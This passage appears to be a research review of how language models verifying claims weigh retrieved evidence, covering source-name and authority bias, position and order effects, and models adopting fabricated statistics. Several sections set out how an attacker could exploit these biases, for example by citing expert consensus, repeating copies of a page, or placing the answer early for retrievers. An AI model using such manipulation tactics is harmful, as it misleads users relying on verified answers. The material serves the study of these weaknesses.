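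The contrast between 68% and 2% probably overstates the effect of the names. The group classified the sites from the agents' choices in the same searches, so a site whose listings were better in some way the requirements missed would be classified as "preferred" and also be chosen more often. But hiding names and addresses weakened the preferences by about six points in each direction. The cleanest test kept the text of two equally suitable results and swapped only their sources. All 12 models chose a result more often when it was attributed to the preferred source. The difference was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

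Part of the study shows how training can produce such a preference. The researchers invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally suitable. When the share was only 20%, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and with an even split they had no preference.

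The models learned to rely on a shop's name much as BERT learned to rely on "did not" in FEVER. Relying on the name is reasonable when two products look equally good and one comes from a shop that had the better product four times out of five. It becomes a mistake when that shop stops being better, or when another seller can use its name.

A shop's name also had more influence when the listing left out information. When no price was given, some agents justified choosing a preferred shop by saying its prices were usually low. After Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both listings, the five models they tested chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 points less often. Names might similarly matter more to a claim verifier when the passages contain little useful information, though this experiment involved only shopping.

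### How well do models judge publishers?

A preference for some sources over others is useful only if it favors the right ones. AuthorityBench (Yao et al., March 2026) compared five open models' judgments of 10,000 web domains with PageRank, a score that is higher for websites with many links from other important sites. At their best settings, the models' rankings correlated with PageRank at between 0.66 and 0.75, and the largest model did best.

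When asked which of two sites had more authority, Qwen3-32B chose the one with the higher PageRank score 99% of the time if the scores were more than five points apart on a ten-point scale, but only 37% of the time if they were less than two points apart. Adding text from the two pages raised the 37% to 73%, though extra text usually made the models worse at ranking longer lists of sites. A rate below 50% suggests that the model was applying a different standard from PageRank, and its standard may be no worse. PageRank counts links, so an expert's obscure blog can score below a popular site whose writers know less about the subject.

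The researchers also checked whether these judgments could improve answers. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects that attract misinformation, with ten web pages for each, and had the models answer each question using either all ten pages or a selection of them.

| Model | All ten pages (%) | Most relevant page only (%) | Most authoritative page only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 66.7 |
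| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 63.3 |

The model itself rated relevance and authority, seeing only web addresses when it rated authority. Choosing the most authoritative page helped all five models, while choosing the most relevant one made four of them less accurate. The relevance result fits the earlier evidence that text closely matching the question can mislead. The gain from authority may be smaller on ordinary questions, because Yao's group chose subjects where obscure sites often give plausible wrong answers, and mixed high-ranking and low-ranking pages.

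PageRank does not directly measure accuracy, so ratings by people who examine news outlets are a useful second comparison. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the home-page text of 2,302 news sites and compared their verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets. The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged a third of them. The models were especially likely to misjudge right-leaning sites that NewsGuard considered reliable.

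The group also asked the models for keywords explaining each verdict. For reliable sites the models often gave phrases such as "local news" and "neutral tone", and for unreliable ones "conspiracy" or "deep state". NewsGuard checks things a home page may not reveal, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors. A later version of the work, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), compared six models with expert ratings and with people doing the same task. According to Sapienza University's summary, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, the models' verdicts resembled the experts' but rested on associations between words. If that is right, an unreliable outlet might improve its rating just by toning down its home page. Editing the pages would be an easy way to test this.

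A model sometimes knows too little about an outlet to rate it, and should say so. Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information.

### Authority or just a good argument?

MillStone, a benchmark by Triedman and Shmatikov, seems at first to offer striking evidence that models defer to authority. It covers 107 contested issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport, with about a thousand arguments from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. The researchers asked nine models to take a side on neutrally worded questions, first without arguments and then with different mixes of arguments for and against. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and the other four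 answered questions on the ten issues that had most divided the first five.

A single dissenting argument could have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When one argument in favor was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a lone dissenting argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue. When the prompt contained no arguments, Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a side, including 83% of the time on gun control. It stopped declining when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

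Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. But every argument came from the same reputable website, so the experiment measures how strongly arguments affect models, not how much authority adds. To separate the two, researchers would have to attribute the same arguments to different sources, such as Britannica and an anonymous forum.

The health insurance result also seems to conflict with the repetition experiments, since one argument outweighed several on the other side. Two differences between the tests could explain this. A dissenting argument adds information that a second copy of a table doesn't. Models also had no prior information about the fictional entities, but they often lean strongly to one side of a public controversy before reading anything, and one argument may be enough to return them to that view.

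### A shared direction inside the model

A model may process official names, citations and claims of consensus in a similar way, even though they look like separate cues. Shih, Winnicki and Cao looked for such a link in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026). They gave small open models a statement that contradicts common knowledge and varied how the prompt presented it. One version was "The grass is definitely purple"; in another, the same claim was described as an unverified rumor. The model then completed the sentence "The grass is", following either the prompt or its own memory.

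As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The group took prompts in which the stated color was correct, and averaged the activations for the high-authority and low-authority versions separately. The difference between the two averages is a direction,

d = mean activations (high authority) − mean activations (low authority).

Adding a multiple of the direction d to the activations should make a rumor affect the model more like an authoritative statement. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of rumors that the model followed from 14% to 76%. Subtracting a multiple of d from the activations for the authoritative versions lowered the share of those that the model followed from 90% to 6%. A random direction of the same size had a much smaller effect.

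The group calculated separate directions for five kinds of cue: authoritative wording, a credible source, cited evidence, a statement of consensus, and the speaker's own confidence. In both Qwen and Llama, a direction calculated from any of the first four also made the model follow the prompt more often when the cue was one of the other three. In Qwen, however, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the answers by only about one point, and the direction calculated from that change had little effect on anything. This agrees with the earlier finding that a more confident rewrite did not help a web page win.

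Pushing a model along a direction shows that the direction can affect its answers, but not that the model normally uses it. To test that, Shih and colleagues exchanged only the part of the activations that lies along d between matching high-authority and low-authority prompts. They measured the result as

gap closure = (rise in following rumors + fall in following authoritative statements) ÷ original gap.

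The gap closure was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo. If the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, the answers to the two kinds of prompt would swap, and the gap closure would be 200%. At 68%, each exchange moved the answers about a third of the way, on average. The direction is therefore part of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

The direction also doesn't control the influence of authority in general. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colors closed only 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for one learned from materials. The experiments also tested conflicts between a prompt and the model's memory, not between two documents. Some prompts said that many people agree, but none repeated a passage, so the results don't explain repetition bias.

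If the shared direction also operates when documents conflict, an attacker who can't pass a web page off as coming from a famous name, such as a government agency, might gain some of the same advantage by citing evidence or saying that experts agree.

### When does an official name deserve trust?

It makes sense to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, because registries record births. But agencies aren't better informed on every subject, and Jakob Schuster and colleagues don't argue that models should always favour institutions. They note that special interests can capture institutions, and cite a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Trusting the institution could also be a mistake in the plover case. If the 30-day figure were attributed to an ornithologist who had watched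 the nests, and a local newspaper reprinted the hotel's 50-day figure, most of the 13 models would probably favour the newspaper.

A more basic problem is that the models followed invented agencies. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights doesn't exist and so has no record of accuracy, but the models followed it because its name sounded like that of a government office. Preferring such names may still be useful when most official-sounding names in a prompt are genuine, but it doesn't help a model distinguish a genuine office from an invented one. Relying on circulation figures and follower counts has the same weakness, since anybody can type them.

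A web address supplied by the retrieval software is harder to fake than a name typed into the passage, but a forger may not need the real site if the model accepts a similar address. A model that doesn't reliably recognize @apfactcheck might also accept a convincing imitation of it.

Repetition is even easier to arrange, because it doesn't require a trusted name. If three websites copy the hotel's blog, "50 days" can appear in the prompt three times, even though the hotel is the only source. Independent reports that agree are good evidence, but a verifier has to establish that they are independent, which it can't do by counting the copies in its prompt.

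## Does the place of evidence in the prompt change the verdict?

A model has a position bias if changing only the order of the passages in its prompt changes its answer. This can happen in two ways. The model may overlook the ornithologists' figure of 30 days because it is deep inside a long prompt, even when nothing else in the prompt disagrees with it. Or it may take in both passages about the plover and favor the hotel's because it came first. Experimenters usually test these separately. Large models do much better on tests of overlooked evidence than older results suggest, but order still matters a good deal when passages conflict.

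### Evidence buried in a long prompt

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was near the beginning or the end, a pattern now known as "lost in the middle". When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points.

Bernardelle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in fact-checking. They joined all the evidence for a claim into one block and inserted it into unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, at eleven depths from the start (0%) to the end (100%). The whole context was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, which made 44 combinations of depth and length. Five open models judged claims from FEVEROUS, ClimateFEVER and HOVER, a dataset whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia pages.

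Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the start or end of the prompt. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's best and worst accuracy on FEVEROUS across the four lengths.

| Depth of the evidence | Best accuracy (%) | Worst accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (start) | 75 | 69 |
| 10% | 65 | 52 |
| 30% | 66 | 52 |
| 50% | 63 | 52 |
| 70% | 65 | 51 |
| 90% | 65 | 54 |
| 100% (end) | 76 | 67 |

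At its worst, with the evidence buried in the prompt, the model was barely more accurate than chance and about ten points less accurate than when it saw only the claim (62%).

"Lost in the middle" is a slightly misleading name for this row, because accuracy was about as low when the evidence was 10% or 90% of the way through the prompt as when it was halfway. With 8,000 tokens, moving the evidence from the start to the 10% position lowered accuracy from at least 69% to 52%. One possible reason is that the evidence interrupts the llama article unless it is placed at the start or end. Retrieved documents usually have clearer boundaries, so the drop might be smaller in a real system.

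The effect of the evidence's depth in the prompt varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B's results varied less with depth than those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Qwen3-32B scored higher with evidence than without it at every depth.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each prompt held 20 documents, with the one containing the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and measured

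gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position.

| Model | Gap in English (points) | Average gap, four languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The gaps for the four largest models were within five points except in Arabic, where three of them had larger gaps. A gap of two points may not mean anything, since the highest of five scores will exceed the lowest even if position has no effect. Most models still did slightly better with the answer near the beginning or end. When Li and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in the two DeepSeek models, accuracy became more even across positions.

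Model size does not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because both tested Qwen3-8B. Its English gap was 3.5 points among the 20 documents, but in the 4,000-token llama text its accuracy on FEVEROUS fell from 80% with the evidence at the start to 55% with it halfway through. The tasks also differ. Li and colleagues asked for a short answer that the model could find in one document, whereas a verifier has to compare a claim with its evidence, which may be in several pieces.

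Their test also provides little evidence about how models handle documents that disagree. One document had the answer, and the other 19 were picked at random from the same dataset rather than chosen to support a different answer, so a model only had to find the right one.

### Two passages in either order

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) is the most direct test of position with conflicting evidence. It uses 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered each question with the documents in both orders.

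On average, the models were right 82.5% of the time when the correct document came before the incorrect one and 71.4% when it came after. With no documents, they were right 82.4% of the time, so putting the correct document first only offset the harm from the incorrect one.

The average gap of 11 points understates how often the order mattered. Suppose a model answers correctly when the correct document comes first and incorrectly when it comes second. It has followed the first document both times. If it does the reverse, it has followed the last document both times. Changes of the second sort partly cancel the first in the accuracy figures, but the two can be separated:

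followed the first both times = (share of answers that changed + accuracy gap) ÷ 2

followed the last both times = (share of answers that changed − accuracy gap) ÷ 2.

The last two columns of the table apply this to the results of Han and colleagues.

| Model | Correct document first (%) | Correct document second (%) | Followed the first both times (%) | Followed the last both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
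| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 61.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5 | 71.3 | 12 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6 | 72.9 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1 | 75.9 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6 | 81.5 | 7 | 5 |

Qwen3.5-9B's two accuracy figures are close, and the difference is not statistically significant. Even so, 11% of its answers changed with the order. The changes barely affected accuracy because the model had no strong preference for one end.

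A model can also be highly confident in opposite answers when the order of the documents changes. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" when the correct document came first and "No" when it came second, each with a probability of almost 1. A developer could not have spotted the problem from the model's confidence in either answer alone.

Two features of the design may have made the models more sensitive to order. The prompt ran the documents together under the single heading "Context", without numbering them. The models also had to answer immediately, with extended reasoning switched off in the two models that use it by default.

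Other studies agree that order matters, but they disagree on how much and on which position has the advantage. Naphade gave models one document on each side of a contested question. Llama-3.1-70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document agreeing with it came first. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favored the first document in all ten conditions, but the size of the advantage varied about fivefold with small changes of wording, such as replacing "is" with "represents". A single figure for a model's position bias is therefore of little use without the prompt used to measure it.

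Models can also favor the evidence that comes last. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave small open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last, and coming last helped the written summary much more than it helped the numbers.

Fewer tests of order have used the strongest models. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *SciTrue* that came out of a competition in checking scientific claims against tables and figures. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 two images, an original and a slightly altered copy, and asked which supported the claim. The model was right 97% of the time when the supporting image came first and 82% when it came second.

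The team checked for an order effect because the competition's development data always listed the supporting version first, so a model that favoured the first image would score well without examining either one carefully. The 15-point difference comes from one model and from images rather than text, so the figure may not hold for web pages. It does show that a very accurate model can still be noticeably sensitive to order.

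### Which passage does a summary draw on?

When sources disagree and none is clearly wrong, a good answer reports all of them. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each passage contributes to such an answer. They gave a small separate model, the scorer, every possible subset S of the passages and calculated v(S), the average log-probability it gave the answer's tokens. A passage's contribution is the rise in v when the passage is added to a subset, averaged so that each subset size counts equally. This is the passage's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a team's result.

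With two passages, A and B, the calculation is short. Suppose v is −2.0 with neither passage, −1.2 with A, −1.6 with B and −1.0 with both. Then

contribution of A = ½ × [(−1.2 + 2.0) + (−1.0 + 1.6)] = 0.7

contribution of B = ½ × [(−1.6 + 2.0) + (−1.0 + 1.2)] = 0.3.

A therefore gets 70% of the credit. Yang and colleagues set any negative contribution to zero before working out the shares.

In summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage got 69% of the credit when the passages described different people or things with the same name, compared with roughly 34% if credit had been shared equally. It got 35% when the passages took different views of an issue (an equal share would have been roughly 22%) and 38% when they differed in level of detail (roughly 19%). Yang and colleagues report that earlier passages got more credit in all seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

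These figures alone don't prove that position was responsible. The datasets may have tended to list the fullest or best-known item first, and a good summary would then draw on that item because of its content. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the passages for two of the smaller models.

| Type of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B, original order (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled (%) | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled (%) |
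|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, different things | 69.0 | 59.0 | 55.2 |
| Different views | 35.0 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| Different levels of detail | 38.4 | 35.3 | 27.4 |

The table gives the share credited to "Evidence 1", but Yang and colleagues do not spell out what that label means after shuffling. If it means whichever passage landed in first place, the results are good evidence of position bias, because shuffling breaks any link between first place and content. If it means the passage that was originally first, wherever it ended up, the results instead point to something in the passage itself. The paper's conclusion that position bias survives shuffling makes sense only on the first reading. On that reading, the fall from 69% to 59% suggests that some of the original advantage came from content.

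Another weakness of the measure is that the scorer is itself a language model and might also favor the first passage. It is somewhat reassuring that two human raters agreed with the scores about as well as they agreed with each other, though both levels of agreement were only moderate. As with the GEO experiments, a larger share of an answer doesn't mean that the model believed the passage.

### Asking twice, shuffling and reasoning first

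The most reliable check is to ask the question in both orders and accept the answer only if it stays the same. Bao and colleagues recommend this for their image pairs but give no results for it, though their two accuracy figures limit what the results could be. If Claude Opus 4.8 was right 97% of the time in one order and 82% in the other, it must have been right in both orders for 79% to 82% of the pairs and wrong in both for at most 3%, so almost all the accepted answers would be correct. The remaining 15% to 21% of pairs would have no accepted answer, and a person or another method would have to settle them.

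The gain is smaller on the health questions. The six models gave the same answer in both orders 81% of the time on average. By the same kind of calculation, about 83% of those answers were right, compared with 77% of all answers. A model that chooses the wrong document for a reason other than its position will often choose it in either order, so asking twice can't detect the error.

Asking in both orders doubles the number of queries when there are two passages. Five passages have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a system with a normal number of search results can only try a sample of the orders.

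Shuffling the passages once, as Naphade suggests, takes almost no extra work. The model is still biased towards the first passage, but chance decides which passage that is. The position bias that remained in the shuffled summaries is therefore not an argument against shuffling. With a single shuffle, however, a user who asks the same question twice may get different verdicts. Averaging the answers over several shuffles would spread the advantage among the passages, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

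There is stronger evidence that reasoning before answering helps models find buried evidence than that it helps them settle conflicts. In a separate multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made six of eight models less sensitive to where the right option appeared. For Qwen3-235B, the gap fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions about documents on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. They judged that in about 25 of these, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting information, which suggests that some of the randomly chosen documents conflicted after all. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and was chosen because reasoning had helped.

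Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning shifted the average probability of "Yes" by less than half a point. This is weak evidence that reasoning has little effect, because changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average, and the models had already given an answer before Naphade asked them to reason. Neither study compared two opposed passages in both orders, with and without reasoning, which would settle the question. Extended reasoning also makes each answer slower and more expensive, and DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on the multiple-choice questions with it switched on.

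Telling a model which source to trust may not remove the effect of order. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested models on images with conflicting descriptions and instructed them to prioritize the image. With this instruction, the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size.

Developers who can access a model's internals can also adjust its activations to reduce the influence of position. Yang and colleagues compared the activations from a prompt containing all the passages with the average of those from each passage alone. The combined activations leaned towards the first passage, so the researchers shifted them back towards the average while the model wrote its answer. On questions where some passages were false, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 35.4%. Another method, which only increases the model's reliance on the prompt as a whole, reached 31.8%,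 so perhaps half of the gain had little to do with position.

### Can an attacker choose the position?

The hotel writes its own blog, but it doesn't assemble the prompt. A retriever ranks the pages, and the developer's software arranges them. If the software keeps the retriever's order, a page that closely matches the question tends to come first, so the hotel's heading could help both by getting the page retrieved and by moving it up the list. If the software shuffles the list, the second benefit disappears, and if it reverses the list, that benefit may become a handicap.

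Position may also matter less with real search results than in experiments with two documents. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave four models the top five passages for factual questions. They compared five ways of arranging the passages, including two based on the positions a model used best. None did significantly better or worse than shuffling. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%.

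Their explanation is that retrievers rank misleading passages highly along with useful ones. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten results from the meaning-based retriever included at least one strongly misleading passage. Putting the highest-ranked passages in the best positions therefore favors misleading passages as well as useful ones. The tests used questions with short factual answers, not claims to verify, and nobody had planted the misleading passages.

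For an attacker, getting a passage into the prompt seems to matter more than where it appears. In a controlled test with Qwen 2.5 7B, Cuconasu and colleagues replaced one of five harmless passages with a strongly misleading one. Accuracy fell by about six points when the misleading passage was in the middle, and by about one point more when it was last. An attacker who still wants a good position can publish several copies of a page. In a shuffled list of five, having three copies instead of one raises the chance that a copy comes first from 20% to 60%, in addition to any benefit from repetition.

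An author does have full control over where the answer appears within a page, and retrievers can be sensitive to its position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared versions of a small retriever whose training data had answers in different parts of the text. The same language model then answered questions using the pages each version retrieved, and its accuracy depended on whether the answers were in the position favored by that version's training. Training on a balanced mixture removed 77% to 84% of this sensitivity. A retriever trained mostly on pages with early answers could rank the hotel's blog above the ornithologists' passage just because the blog gives its figure sooner.

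## Do models act on their own recognition that evidence is unreliable?

A model might agree, when asked, that a beach hotel is a poor authority on plover eggs, yet still repeat the hotel blog's answer of "50 days" when the blog appears in its prompt. Earlier experiments suggested such a gap. In ConflictingQA, a model's credibility ratings bore little relation to which passages determined the answer, and Jakob Schuster's group found that models sometimes followed the source they had called less credible. Three studies from 2026 measure the gap directly by testing separately whether a model recognizes a weakness in the evidence and whether that weakness changes its answer. They find that the gap exists, but that its size depends heavily on the model and on how easy the weakness is to see.

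### One analyst against three colleagues

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number and somebody asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In the venture-capital version, a senior partner, a bank, a customer company and the investment team's own analyst each give a figure for the share of a company's customers who stay with it. The marketing version is about the return on an advertising campaign, and the public-health version is about how many people in a county have a disease.

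The analyst's message comes in six versions. The table shows how they differ in the venture-capital chat when the analyst's figure is 75%.

| Version | Support for the figure |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" and nothing else |
| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
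| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, plus an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Unsuitable method | Jargon about a "cohort baseline" and a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Unsuitable method, fit statistic | The same jargon, plus R² = 0.89 |

The figures in the message are enough to show that the interval is impossible. With 2,400 accounts and a rate of 75%, sampling error alone gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval only 0.06 percentage points wide would need about eight million accounts.

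To measure how far a model follows the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use the Source Preference Index,

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%, with an impossible interval of 48.97–49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52–55%. Taking the midpoint,

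SPI = (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86.

The model's answer moved 86% of the way from the three sources that agreed to the one that disagreed, even though its written reasoning described the analyst's interval as suspicious.

### What moved the estimate

Pradhan and Goley tested six models: Claude 4.5 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When the analyst was alone against the other three, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.45 over a bare claim. Most of that rise came from the description of the method, and the statistics added a little more. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.474.

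The unsuitable jargon barely increased the analyst's influence on the models' estimates. This is encouraging because it suggests that technical language alone does not persuade a model. But the jargon versions also left out concrete details, such as the 18 months of data, so the models may have been responding to that omission rather than recognizing that the method was wrong for the job. OLMo was less discerning when asked to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate. It chose the analyst 9% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim and 78% of the time when the claim came with the jargon and its fit statistic.

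Two cues that might influence a human colleague made little difference. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by about 0.02, and presenting the boss as a senior partner rather than a peer did not change it on average. But some of the disclosures were odd. In one, the public-health analyst mentions that the same model predicted the spring surge two weeks before official surveillance detected it, which sounds more like a recommendation than a conflict of interest.

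### Do the models see the fabrication at all?

To show that models fail to use what they know, researchers must first show that the models know it. Pradhan and Goley therefore showed each model the analyst's message by itself, told it that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems. All six models found fault with every message, including the valid ones. Since an objection alone didn't show that a model had spotted a real flaw, the researchers counted how often a model named the specific flaw.

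In the venture-capital case, the models named the flaw at least 95% of the time, and some worked out how wide the interval should have been. In the marketing case, they named it between 0% and 23% of the time. The flaw there is a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so a test that compares the actual split with every possible one cannot give a p-value below about 0.0003. But the analyst never says which test produced the number, and an ordinary t-test has no such limit, so a model had a fair reason not to object.

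The flawed version of the public-health message has a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical data, while the valid version has 0.71. Pradhan and Goley put the highest published correlation for such data at about 0.87. Five models named this flaw at least 75% of the time, and GPT-5.4 named it 20% of the time. It is reasonable to suspect a correlation of 0.97, but nobody can rule it out from the message alone.

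The three cases still differ once the other sources are back in the prompt, which suggests that models don't ignore what they recognize. The next table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, across every pattern of agreement among the sources. An equal share would be 25%.

| Case and model | Named the flaw in isolation (%) | Share, method only (%) | Share, valid statistics (%) | Share, impossible statistics (%) |
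|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Venture capital, Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
| Venture capital, GPT-5.4 | 100 | 45 | 62 | 46 |
| Marketing, Opus 4.5 | 15 | 66 | 77 | 80 |
| Marketing, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 77 | 87 | 88 |
| Marketing, GPT-5.4 | 23 | 67 | 72 | 76 |
| Public health, Opus 4.5 | 96 | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Public health, Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
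| Public health, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 61 | 69 | 76 |

In venture capital, adding impossible statistics gave the analyst almost no advantage over the method alone with these three models. This is rational by Pradhan and Goley's own standard, because impossible statistics deserve no more credit than no statistics. Opus went further when asked to name the most credible source, choosing the analyst 94% of the time with the method alone but 52% with the impossible interval added. With the interval added, it also named the analyst as the least trustworthy source 31% of the time, up from 0%. So the paper's general conclusion, that models don't use their ability to detect fabrication when they combine sources, is too strong for these models when the fabrication is most obvious.

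The marketing result is poor evidence of a gap for the opposite reason, since the models rarely recognized the flaw in the first place.

Two other results are better evidence. The other three models (Haiku, Qwen and OLMo) nearly always named the venture-capital flaw in isolation, yet the impossible statistics still had 53% to 64% of the extra influence that valid ones had. In public health, Opus and Sonnet named the flaw almost every time, but the analyst influenced them more with a correlation of 0.97 than with one of 0.71. They seem to have taken the higher number as a sign of a very good analysis.

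Even here, the reviewer's prompt both removes the other sources and tells the model to look for errors. Part of the gap may exist only because the model was asked to check the statistics. A more direct test would ask for a review of the analyst's message with the rest of the chat still in the prompt. An effect of the instruction would still matter to anyone using a claim verifier, because users who ask for a verdict rarely also ask for an audit of each source.

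### Doubting a figure and using it anyway

Five of the models show their written reasoning, so Pradhan and Goley had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label whether that reasoning expressed doubt about the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst. The reasoning expressed doubt about the statistic in 12% to 29% of venture capital trials and in at most 6% of trials in the other two cases.

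In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and case, the model still endorsed the analyst in more than half of the trials where it had raised a doubt. Qwen, for example, described an interval as almost too precise, decided to assume it was correct, and adopted the analyst's 75% outright.

Endorsing a source after questioning one of its numbers can be reasonable. An analyst with 18 months of data may have copied the wrong interval, and the estimate could still be the best of the four. A careful colleague might ignore the interval but still give the estimate some weight because of its method, or might reasonably wonder what else in the message was made up.

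The labels are also rough. On 100 trials that one of the researchers labeled by hand, the judge found questioning in 21 and the researcher in 24, but both found it in only 13. Written reasoning may also not show everything that affects the estimate. Opus questioned the venture-capital statistic in only 15% of trials, yet on average the impossible interval did not make the analyst more convincing, so Opus may have discounted the interval more often than it mentioned.

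### What happens inside the network

Pradhan and Goley then looked for signs of these judgments in the activations of Qwen and OLMo using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. If a probe can tell two kinds of prompt apart, the activations contain some information about the difference. The researchers trained each probe on one of the three subjects and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by memorizing details of a single chat.

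Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random example of the first kind above a random example of the second, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes for sound versus unsuitable methods averaged 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for valid versus impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56. Both models therefore represent something general about the kind of method a source describes, but nothing comparable about whether its statistics are possible.

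The probes for statistics scored much higher, at 0.87 and 0.88, when the networks read the analyst's message in isolation, but this score also counts a consistently reversed ranking as a success. A probe trained on the public-health messages ranked the venture-capital ones exactly backwards every time, which counted as perfect separation. In isolation, the venture-capital and marketing flaws shared a signal, but the public-health flaw had the opposite one, so no single signal marked impossible numbers in all three subjects. The information was sometimes still detectable in the full chat. A probe trained and tested on venture-capital chats in OLMo scored 0.995, although it may have detected only the unusual digits.

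Probes can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers used causal tracing on Qwen to see what affected the estimate. They disrupted the estimate by adding random noise to the words in which the analyst supports the figure, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the estimate recovered. In the earlier layers, restoring the activations at the analyst's words repaired the estimate. From about layer 50 of 64, the estimate depended instead on the last position in the prompt, where the network produces its answer. The pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the sources agreed with the analyst, the wording of the message had almost no effect.

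In this test the model had to answer without reasoning first, so the results describe its initial reading and not any checking it might do later. However, reasoning did not help much in the behavioral experiment. In four models that could run with or without it, impossible statistics were about as convincing as valid ones in both modes.

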